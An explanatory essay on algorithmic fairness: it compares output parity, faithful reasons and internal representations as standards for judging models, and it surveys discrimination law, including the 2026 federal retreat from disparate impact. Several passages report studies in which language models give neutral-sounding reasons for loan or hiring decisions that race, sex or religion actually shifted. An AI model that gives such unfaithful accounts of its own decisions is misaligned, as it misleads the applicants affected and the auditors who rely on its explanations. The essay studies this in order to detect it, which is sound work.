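# Should a model's fairness be judged by its outputs, its reasons or its internal representations?

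## What would it mean to judge a model by its outputs, its reasons or its internals?

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science, law and philosophy that studies whether computer systems treat people fairly when they decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. Most of these systems are models. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher gives the example of a program that computes a borrower's probability of default from salary and age. The program is a model because it represents the real relationship between salary, age and default. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, called parameters, until it makes as few errors as possible on past cases.

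Someone who calls such a model unbiased may mean that its decisions treat groups alike, that the reasons it gives for its decisions are true and acceptable, or that nothing inside it responds to race or sex. These are separate claims, so two competent auditors who check different ones can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### One lender and a thousand applicants

Suppose a lender has 1,000 mortgage applications, 500 from White applicants and 500 from Black applicants. Each file lists the applicant's name, postcode, income, debts, repayment history and the size of the loan requested, but not their race. The Black applicants have lower incomes on average but equally good repayment histories. The lender passes every file to a language model, which returns a decision and a short explanation. Real lenders generally have not gone this far. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) note in *Fair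 outputs, Biased Internals* that language models usually do worse than older statistical models on tables of financial figures. They see a possible role for language models in the parts of credit work that involve reading text.

Race is a *protected attribute* here, a trait that law or morality forbids using as the basis for certain decisions. The postcode is a *proxy*, a permitted input that gives information about a protected attribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a lender's algorithm that learns, from data without racial labels, that ZIP codes predict repayment. Because American housing is segregated, the algorithm then rejects a disproportionate number of Black borrowers. Names and the colleges listed on a CV can also act as proxies.

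Philosophers disagree about when a proxy should count as a forbidden stand-in for a trait such as race. On one account in the Encyclopedia, a strong enough correlation is sufficient. A narrower account includes only proxies that predict the outcome solely because they correlate with race, which excludes postcode because it also correlates with wealth. An account based on history includes postcode, because past housing discrimination helps explain its correlation with race. US courts have at times looked at intention instead, asking whether somebody chose the proxy in order to select by race.

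The model's *output* is its decision, approve or deny. Its *stated reason* is the explanation it gives for that decision, such as "debts too high for this income". Many language models also write their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that text the *chain of thought*.

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it is usually trained further to follow instructions. It turns the words of a file into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of stages called *layers*, each of which recalculates them. The numbers a layer produces for a particular file are its *activations*. They change with every file, while the model's parameters stay fixed. An *internal representation* is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something, such as the applicant's income or race.

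Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, looked for such a pattern in Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 48 layers. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same financial details, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. At each layer, they subtracted one application's activations from the other's and averaged the result over all pairs. The length of this average difference was near zero at the first layer, rose to about 1,200 at the second-to-last and fell to about 8 at the last. Near its peak, it was roughly 1% of the size of the activations as a whole. The model approved both groups at almost the same rate, 27.27% for the White-associated names and 27.13% for the Black-associated ones.

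### The three standards

*Behavioural parity* means equal treatment as measured in a model's decisions. It has a group version and an individual version. The group version, in its simplest form, requires that the lender approve the same share of each group:

P(approve | Black) = P(approve | White).

Other forms compare error rates instead of approval rates. In the individual version, f(r, x) is the decision on an applicant of race r whose other details are x, and parity requires f(Black, x) = f(White, x) for every x. A *matched-pair test* checks this by giving the model two files that differ only in a sign of race. *Fairness Invariants* (2026), a paper on discriminatory faults in software, adopts the individual version but sensibly requires details that depend logically on the attribute to change with it. For example, changing a file from male to female also changes "husband" to "wife".

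The standard for stated reasons has two parts, and a model can meet either without the other. The reasons must be *faithful*, meaning that they name what actually changed the decision, and *acceptable*, meaning that a lender may properly decide on those grounds. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that it makes sense to speak of an algorithm's motivating reasons, and suggests asking what caused or explains its treatment of a person. Faithfulness as defined here doesn't require motivating reasons, because it only compares the stated reasons with what caused the decision.

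The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two arguments for demanding reasons in addition to equal decisions. An explanation lets the applicant find a mistake and have it corrected, and giving one may also be part of treating a person with respect, whether or not there is a mistake. A rejected borrower can also use the reasons to work out what to fix before applying again. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four language models real mortgage files twice, once with the figures of a neighbourhood with a large minority population and once with those of a mostly White one. One model, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at nearly equal rates. Yet among the files it denied in both versions, it attached significantly more reasons for denial to the minority-area version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group tested.

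The internal standard comes in a strict form and a lenient one. Under the strict form, the model must not *encode* race. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as encoding group membership if someone can recover it from the model's internal activations better than chance. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict group membership from those activations. Under the lenient form, the model may encode race but must not *use* it, meaning that the representation must not affect the decision. Researchers test for use by altering the activations and checking whether decisions change.

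Parikh and colleagues draw two consequences from their definition that matter for the lender. First, whether a model encodes race depends on the applicants as well as on the model. Suppose a model uses only income. It does not encode race among applicants whose incomes are unrelated to race, but it does among this lender's applicants, because anyone who can read off the income can guess the race somewhat better than by chance. Second, under the strict form of the definition, a model that does not encode race must have equal approval rates. The model computes its decision from its internal numbers, so if those numbers have the same distribution in both groups, the decisions must too. Any model with unequal approval rates therefore encodes race in this sense, even if nothing about how it works is objectionable. Parikh and colleagues conclude that the ability to read group membership from a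 model does not by itself explain unfairness.

### Four models that separate them

Now let the lender try four models on the same 1,000 files.

*Dormant* decides on repayment history. A probe can read race from its activations, but the decision does not depend on it.

*Income-only* approves anyone whose income exceeds a fixed fraction of the loan, and says so.

*Cancelling* starts from repayment history but is harsher on Black applicants with salaried jobs and more lenient on Black applicants who are self-employed. If they had been White, it would have approved 40 of the Black applicants it denies and denied 40 of those it approves. Its explanations mention race.

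*Unspoken* also starts from repayment history and denies 40 Black applicants it would have approved if they had been White. Its explanations refer to debts and income.

| Model | Approved, White / Black (of 500 each) | Black applicants whose decision changes if only the sign of race changes | Stated reasons | Race inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 300 / 300 | 0 | Faithful and acceptable | Encoded, not used |
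| Income-only | 350 / 250 | 0 | Faithful; acceptable if income is | Readable through income; no effect of its own |
| Cancelling | 300 / 300 | 80 (40 each way) | Faithful, not acceptable | Encoded and used |
| Unspoken | 300 / 260 | 40 (all to the applicant's cost) | Acceptable on their face, not faithful | Encoded and used |

All four fail the strict internal standard, while Dormant and Cancelling both pass the group version of behavioural parity. Someone who reads only the explanations would accept Unspoken and object to Cancelling.

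Gemma-3-12B imperfectly resembles Dormant in Tripathy and Buckmann's test. Its approval rates matched while an internal difference grew, but when they added a magnified copy of that difference back into the model's middle layers, most approvals of White-named applicants turned into denials. A representation can have no effect on decisions in ordinary use and still change them when amplified, so calling it "unused" doesn't mean it can't affect a decision.

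People who agree on every fact about Income-only can still disagree about whether it is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a bank's algorithm with no access to race scores the average Black applicant lower because of lower income and wealth. If past injustice produced that gap, the bank may compound the injustice by acting on it. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, attributes the disagreement to different beliefs about what causes disparities. People who attribute them mainly to individuals' own conduct tend to find a model fair if it is blind to race, while those who attribute them to social structures tend to find that blindness discriminatory. The two sides' concerns correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact in American law. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic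 Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, define disparate treatment as intentional discrimination on the basis of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact as disproportionate harm to a protected group, which needs no proof of intent. In lending, a federal rule in force since 21 July 2026 asserts that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

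The Cancelling case is awkward for anyone who trusts totals, because opposing effects can offset each other. Fleisher discusses a college admissions program that judges White applicants accurately, picks Black applicants at random and still satisfies a parity condition. Effects can also offset each other inside a model. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026), a paper on medical images, writes a model's score as a constant plus a sum of contributions, one for each internal feature. If one feature lowers a group's average score by four points and another raises it by four, the group's average score does not change. Matched pairs can reveal such offsets if the auditor counts the changes in each direction and does not simply subtract one count from the other. The two decisions differed in 22 of Tripathy and Buckmann's 1,500 pairs, with 12 favouring the White-associated name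 and 10 favouring the other. That is about 1.5% of pairs, which looks like noise, compared with 16% in Cancelling.

Offsetting is not always a defect. Lam describes a form of affirmative action in which a model uses race to make up for bias in the applicant's data, and its supporters call the result fair because the two effects cancel. That correction is meant to help the people whom the data disadvantage. In Cancelling, by contrast, salaried applicants lose and self-employed applicants gain, so the gains of one group of 40 do not compensate the 40 who lost their loans.

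Some commercial models behave much like Unspoken. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for "unverbalised biases": factors that shift a model's decisions in matched files to a statistically significant degree, but that its reasoning cites in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of loan files given to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. The model rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejected file and as outweighed by other strengths in the approved one. Over 2,500 applications, membership of a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias"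 to mean a systematic shift and leave open whether a given shift is wrong. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) likewise found that models gave neutral-sounding justifications for hiring decisions that race and sex had influenced.

### Unfairness, evidence and certification

Much of the disagreement over the three standards comes from failing to distinguish between what makes a decision unfair, what is evidence that it is unfair, and what a certifier can check.

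Fleisher treats parity criteria as evidence about fairness. An unequal rate can be a good reason to suspect a model without being what is wrong with it, just as a suspect's fingerprints on the murder weapon are evidence of guilt but aren't what makes the suspect guilty. A murderer may wear gloves, and the prints may belong to an innocent person whose knife was stolen. Hedden takes a similar view of most such criteria. He argues that violating them neither constitutes nor entails unfairness, though it may be some evidence of it. Equal approval rates are an especially poor definition of fairness, since a model that predicted every borrower's conduct perfectly would violate them whenever the groups repaid at different rates.

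On this view, Unspoken is unfair because 40 Black applicants were denied loans on account of their race. The gap between 300 and 260 approvals is evidence of that. The lender could close the gap by denying 40 more White applicants at random, leaving 260 approvals in each group, but the 40 Black applicants would still have no loans. This kind of repair, which Fleisher calls news management, changes the evidence but leaves the unfairness in place.

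The strength of the other standards also depends on whether they are used to define fairness or as evidence of it. Having faithful and acceptable reasons is close to what many people think fairness is, at least when the complaint is that race played a part. The text a model writes about itself is weaker as evidence, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat the chain of thought as one more output to monitor, with no special authority about what happened inside the model. Whether an internal representation of race is good evidence of unfair decisions depends on how internal differences relate to changes in output. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark that measures both in recommendation systems, describes that relationship as unresolved.

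A certifier's checks depend on its access to the model. With only the lender's record of decisions, a certifier cannot distinguish Dormant from Cancelling. Submitting invented files will separate them within an afternoon and will also catch Unspoken. The certifier needs the activations to establish that Dormant encodes race. Tripathy and Buckmann could study Gemma's activations because Google publishes the model's parameters. One advantage of statistical criteria, according to Hedden, is that they don't require access to an algorithm's inner workings, which may be proprietary. A lender that rents a closed model over the internet can run matched pairs on it but can't see its activations, so the lender would have no way to show that it complied with a rule against encoding race.

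## Does discrimination law look at effects, reasons or motives?

Courts that enforce discrimination statutes in the United States, Britain and the European Union look at three things: a practice's effect on a group, the ground on which somebody treated a person worse, and the purpose of the treatment. A ground is the consideration behind a decision, such as an applicant's sex. A purpose, or motive, is what the decision-maker hoped to achieve, and it can be benevolent. The statutes apply to employers, lenders and public bodies, and none of them prohibits a model from encoding race. American law has long allowed some claims based on effects alone, but since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to end those claims, or to keep effects only as evidence of purpose.

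### Liability for effects

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Until 1965, the Duke Power company confined Black workers at one of its North Carolina plants to the labouring department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require new staff outside the labouring department to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined before these rules kept doing the same jobs satisfactorily.

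In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found that it had not meant to discriminate. The justices held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance.

Congress wrote this doctrine, disparate impact, into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A claim that goes to trial has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch:

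1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The worker never has to prove what the employer wanted, but does have to name a practice. The Court had required this in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were non-White and most of the other staff were White. The justices feared that employers would adopt racial quotas if they could be sued over the racial makeup of their workforce alone. The 1991 Act kept the requirement, but it lets workers treat a whole decision process as one practice if they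 can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This exception helps anyone suing over a neural network.

An employer can't defend a discriminatory step in hiring or promotion by showing that the final totals are equal. Connecticut once required employees who wanted to become supervisors to pass a written test. About 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the White candidates passed, but the state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the White candidates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Black candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects each individual and not only the group. An employer that hired with something like the Cancelling model, whose harshness to some Black applicants offsets its leniency to others, therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that it had accepted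 300 applicants from each group.

### When the Constitution requires a purpose

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, and the Supreme Court has read it more narrowly than Title VII. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. failed a written test of verbal skill about four times as often as White applicants. The Court found no constitutional violation because nobody had shown a racially discriminatory purpose. It also worried that a rule based on effects alone would call into question many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden one race more than another.

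Officials seldom announce a discriminatory purpose, so the Court explained how to look for one in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). An almost entirely White suburb of Chicago had refused to rezone a plot for low- and moderate-income housing. The Court told judges to consider how unequal the effect was, the history of the decision, the events just before it, any departure from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials had said at the time. The Court weighed this evidence and ruled for the suburb.

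A legislature can foresee that a law will harm a group without having a discriminatory purpose. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans absolute preference for civil service jobs, although over 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney had scored well in the examinations but was repeatedly ranked below veterans with lower marks. The Court held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on a group.

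Under these cases, two public agencies could run identical copies of Income-only, the model that approves anyone whose income is high enough for the loan, and only one might be violating the Constitution, because its officials chose income to keep Black applicants out. No test of outputs, explanations or activations could tell the two copies apart, so the evidence would be in the officials' emails and meeting minutes.

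### False reasons as evidence

A private employer who acts because of race is liable for disparate treatment, but will usually have given another reason. *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) gave courts a procedure for such cases. Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, was laid off by McDonnell Douglas and then helped block the roads to its plant in protest. When the company later advertised for mechanics, he applied, and it rejected him, citing the protest.

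Under the procedure, the applicant first shows that he belonged to a racial minority, applied for an open job he was qualified for, and was rejected while the employer went on looking. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. The applicant may answer that this reason is a *pretext*, a false reason that hides the real one. The Court suggested that Green might show pretext with evidence that the company had kept White workers who had committed comparable acts.

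An employer's false reason can be evidence of discrimination. An employer normally knows why it rejected somebody, so if it gives an untrue reason, it may well be hiding a worse one. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a judge who disbelieves the employer's reason may find discrimination but does not have to. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), it confirmed that this disbelief, together with the applicant's initial showing, can be enough to find discrimination.

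The inference is harder to draw from a model's explanation. Unspoken's explanations are false, since they cite debts and income where race made the difference. But a lender that passed them on in good faith was not concealing anything, whether or not the model itself can have reasons. Appeals courts have generally refused to find pretext where an employer honestly believed a mistaken reason, and a lender could try the same argument. The argument would be weak if the lender had already seen the results of a matched-pair test.

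### Britain and the EU: a ground without a motive

British law requires less. Under the Equality Act 2010, *direct discrimination* is treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The courts had already ruled, under earlier statutes, that a good motive does not excuse it. Birmingham had about 540 grammar-school places a year for boys and 360 for girls, so girls needed higher marks to get in. The council had inherited the imbalance and did not want to disadvantage girls. In *R v Birmingham City Council* (1989), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the council had still discriminated.

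In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so only he had to pay the 75 pence entry fee. The council meant to help people living on pensions, but the judges asked whether Mr James would have been treated the same way if he had been a woman. He would have got in free, so he won by three votes to two.

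That question can't settle every case. When the criterion is not itself based on the protected characteristic, British courts ask why the decision-maker acted. Under *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the reason can be a prejudice the decision-maker was unaware of. It isn't obvious how a judge would apply that test to a model that had learned to rely on postcodes.

*Indirect discrimination* is the British and European counterpart of disparate impact. It occurs when a provision, criterion or practice applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A defendant can justify it as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, whereas direct discrimination generally has no such defence (age is an exception in Britain). The EU's race equality directive of 2000 draws the same distinction. In the *CHEZ* case of 2015, a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted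 its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at under two metres elsewhere. It said this was to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons relating to ethnic origin. If not, the company still had to show that the practice was appropriate and necessary.

*Essop v Home Office* (2017) would be the most helpful case for an applicant facing an opaque model. Civil servants in the British Home Office had to pass an assessment before promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates had to show that the assessment led to the disadvantage, but did not have to explain why it did. The employer could then try to justify the assessment.

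Unspoken shows how far American and British law have diverged on direct discrimination. If a British lender used it, the question from *James* would be easy to answer, because each of the 40 applicants would have got the loan but for their race. An American lender could have a stronger defence. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the act applies only when a protected characteristic is "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision". It also reasons that a decision made without regard to race would be the same if the applicant's race were different. When a human loan officer's decision depends on race, the officer is usually aware of it. In Unspoken the decision changes with race, although perhaps nobody at the lender is aware of it, so the lender's lawyer could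 cite the opinion's first point and the applicant's lawyer the second. The opinion is clearer about proxies, concluding that a creditor who picks a neutral-looking input because he believes it tracks race is discriminating intentionally.

### Is disparate impact a wrong or a clue?

The American debate over disparate impact involves a distinction like Fleisher's between what makes a decision unfair and what is evidence of unfairness. Disparate impact law prohibits practices that shut out a group for no good business reason. One view is that it does so because of the harm to the people shut out. The other is that the law is aimed only at intentional discrimination, and that unexplained harm to a group helps expose employers who hide their intentions.

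The Office of Legal Counsel takes the rival view in its opinion of 9 June 2026. Its main argument is about incentives. Nearly every job qualification has an unequal effect on some group, so an employer who can be liable for effects alone has a reason to keep adjusting its decisions by race until the numbers look safe. The government may not discriminate by race itself, and the lawyers argue that it may not push private employers into doing so either. They therefore interpret Title VII as prohibiting only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and they adjust each of the three steps to match:

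- The worker must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and must offer facts to that effect from the very start of the lawsuit.
- The employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores count as job-related unless the worker proves otherwise.
- The worker's alternative must work equally well, cost included. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the worker loses.

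*Griggs* is an obstacle for this view because the Court ruled against the employer even though it accepted that the employer had no discriminatory intent. The opinion's reply is that there was at least a serious risk of intent, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced its new tests on the day the law took effect. That is persuasive as history, but the justices did not base their decision on it. They wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation.

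The text of the 1991 Act also supports the view that the effects themselves are the wrong. For disparate impact claims, it requires the employer to prove job-relatedness and has no intent element. It also allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact, which would be strange if every disparate impact case were really about intent. The Office of Legal Counsel doesn't claim that its reading is the most natural one. It relies on a rule that lawyers should avoid an interpretation that would make a statute unconstitutional if another is possible, so the strength of its argument depends largely on whether the constitutional problem is as serious as it believes.

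The National Women's Law Center (2026) defends the disparate-impact standard, arguing that it makes employers use job-related criteria when they hire, fire and promote. An applicant who loses a job because of a useless test is harmed even if the employer meant well. Stacey Young, a former Justice Department civil rights lawyer quoted in JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), points out that discriminatory outcomes do not always come from explicit animus.

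The argument about quotas has some force, but the second step weakens it by letting an employer keep a test that predicts performance, whatever the totals. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that proving this is expensive, and complains that federal guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for a single validation study. That is a good reason to shorten the list, but a weaker one for excusing an employer from showing that its test works.

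### Where American law stands in December 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Federal agencies have been carrying out the policy statute by statute.

In a rule of 10 December 2025, the Justice Department rescinded the parts of its Title VI regulations that prohibited unintentional disparate effects. Title VI of the 1964 Act covers bodies that receive federal money, such as universities and police departments. The change matters because, as the lawyers de Kervor and Levine explain, only federal agencies have been able to enforce such regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) ended enforcement by private plaintiffs.

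In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court interpreted section 2 of the Voting Rights Act as imposing liability only where circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Louisiana had drawn a second district in which minority voters were a majority, to comply with section 2. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*, the Court held that section 2 had not required this district and that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. A critic writing for Just Security objects that Congress amended section 2 in 1982 specifically to cover practices that result in unequal opportunity, and put the word "results" in the text. *Callais* does not govern employment, but six weeks later the Office of Legal Counsel adopted its "strong inference" test for Title VII.

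On 12 June 2026 the same office argued, mostly from the statute's text, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create disparate-impact liability. The Supreme Court has found such liability in statutes with phrases that refer to consequences, such as "otherwise adversely affect", and the act has no such phrase. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in 2024 that every district and appellate court to face the issue had accepted disparate impact under the act, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The Office of Legal Counsel says those courts either did not examine the point or relied on the act's legislative history, and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In 2018 the office had itself advised informally that the act could reasonably be read to include disparate impact, but that advice relied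 on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

On 7 August 2026, the FTC also undertook not to pursue disparate-impact claims in any context, though it will still sue lenders who discriminate intentionally (*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, is preparing to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for identifying suspicious gaps in selection rates. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

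These are mostly decisions about what the federal government will enforce. The Title VII opinion does not bind the courts, as JURIST notes, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims. The FTC says its statement does not override state or local law.

| Law | Legal basis for claims about effects | Federal position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment: race, sex, religion and others) | *Griggs*; statute since 1991 | Effects count only as a sign of likely intent |
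| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) | The June opinion on Title VII leaves age aside |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Statute bars criteria that "tend to screen out" disabled people | June opinion on credit accepts that the text covers effects |
| Fair Housing Act | *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | Housing department among those retreating |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lower courts only | Justice Department, consumer bureau and FTC all reject such claims |
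| Title VI (recipients of federal money) | Agency regulations, with no private suits | Justice Department has rescinded its own |

### Intent without disproportionate harm

*Washington v. Davis* settled that an unequal effect without a discriminatory purpose does not violate the Constitution. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the reverse case, in which a group alleges a discriminatory purpose but has not fared worse overall.

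Montgomery County, Maryland, runs four selective middle schools. About a decade ago the district began considering poverty levels at applicants' schools, and the share of Asian American students fell because many of them attended affluent schools. Parents sued in 2020. The district then moved to a lottery for pupils who score high enough on standardised tests, with a higher bar for those at affluent schools, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The parents say the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. The district calls it a colour-blind lottery.

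The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal of the suit because Asian American pupils' share of the places was still larger than their share of the applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether the parents must show an "aggregate disparate impact" (Somin, 2026, *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*), meaning that the targeted group's share of the places was smaller than its share of the applicants. Somin, a law professor whose wife represented the parents in a similar Virginia case, thinks the Fourth Circuit's rule would allow deliberate discrimination against any group that does well.

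He has a point. Suppose Asian American pupils are 30% of applicants and get 45% of places, and officials who think this is too many devise a rule that cuts their share to 31%. Under the Fourth Circuit's benchmark nobody has a claim, because 31% is still more than their share of applicants, even though some pupils lost places because officials wanted fewer Asian American pupils. The benchmark is a group parity test, and like other tests based on totals it can miss harm to individuals. The district also has a serious argument. If harm is instead measured as the drop from last year's share, whatever share the old policy happened to produce becomes an entitlement, and a district could hardly change its admissions without inviting a lawsuit.

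The Court should hear argument in the coming months. A win for the parents would revive their suit but would not decide whether the district had the purpose they allege. It would also mean that a public agency using a screening model could not defend itself against evidence of a discriminatory purpose just by showing that the targeted group did well overall.

### Does disparate impact suit algorithms better than people?

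Many legal scholars expect disparate impact law to fail against algorithms. They say that models are black boxes, that companies invoke trade secrets, and that the elements of a claim were designed for another kind of decision. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that this consensus "has it backwards" and that algorithms have three helpful properties.

An algorithm is *consistent*, meaning it applies the same criteria to everybody, while a manager's view of a résumé may depend on the time of day. Language models involve some randomness, but their overall pattern is stable enough to measure. Kim and Eisler cite a study in which the models evaluated about 361,000 résumés and showed consistent racial and gender disparities. An algorithm is also *replicable*, so an expert can run it again with altered inputs. Finally, it is *flat*, by which they mean that it is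 a single process, with no moods, habits or office culture to separate out.

This helps most at the third step of a Title VII claim, where the plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory alternative. An expert can remove an input from a model or retrain it on better data, then measure how accuracy and the disparity change, which nobody can do with a manager's intuition. The requirement to name a particular practice also becomes easier to meet, because a screening model is a single practice applied to every applicant. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), by contrast, a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women failed because thousands of store managers had used their own discretion, and the Supreme Court could find no common way in which they had used it.

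Some kinds of opacity matter more than others. If even the developer can't explain how the model reaches its scores, the worker can still complete the first step, because comparing outcomes by race requires only inputs and outputs. Kim and Eisler are right about this, and *Griggs* and *Essop* both support them. They also argue that an employer that can't explain its model will struggle to prove business necessity, but this is less certain. The employer could show that high scorers later did well in the job, which doesn't require knowing how the model works, and under the Office of Legal Counsel's standard it might not need to show even that much.

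Secrecy is the more serious obstacle, as Kim and Eisler largely concede. Applicants often do not know that a model screened them, and they see only their own rejection, not the rates for each group. An expert who wants to test an alternative needs the model, or at least its training data. Kim and Eisler call this a shortage of information rather than a defect in the law. They propose letting testers with invented applications sue, requiring companies to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to aggregate results. The distinction is fair, but a worker who can't get the evidence still loses. Two of the remedies depend on federal agencies that have just promised to give up disparate-impact enforcement, unless states take over.

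Kim and Eisler also try to satisfy sceptics of disparate impact by saying that their claim holds even if the doctrine's only purpose is to expose hidden intent. But a clean measurement of a model's disparity is weak evidence of what the employer wanted. The disparity may arise from patterns in historical data, which is the kind of innocent explanation that the Office of Legal Counsel wants workers to rule out, and Kim and Eisler themselves describe models as "motivationally flat". An employer might reveal its intent later, if somebody shows it an equally good model with a smaller disparity and it refuses to switch. Algorithms do make effects easier to prove. That is a large advantage if the law treats the effects themselves as the wrong, but a much smaller one if it treats them only as evidence of motive.

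Intent is easy to see when someone has written it into the software. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. An applicant had discovered the rule through a single matched-pair test, applying twice with different dates of birth.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of the harder kind of case. Workday sells software that many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and received only rejections, often outside business hours and once in less than an hour. He sued in 2023. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed his case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the claims that survived two rounds of motions to dismiss were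 all for disparate impact, based on race, disability and age.

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She treated the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a "unified policy", a finding that the women in the Wal-Mart case could not obtain. After more evidence has come in, Workday may argue that the applicants' situations differ too much and ask her to break up the group.

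The change in federal policy threatens the three original claims to different degrees. The race claim falls under Title VII, so it would become much harder to win if the courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading. The disability claim rests on a statute that mentions selection criteria that screen people out. The constitutional argument does not affect the age claim, but Workday has attacked that claim on other grounds, and two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age statute allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026) reports that the charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, asked in February 2026 to file a brief against Workday's motion. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC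 supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on algorithms that it later deleted.

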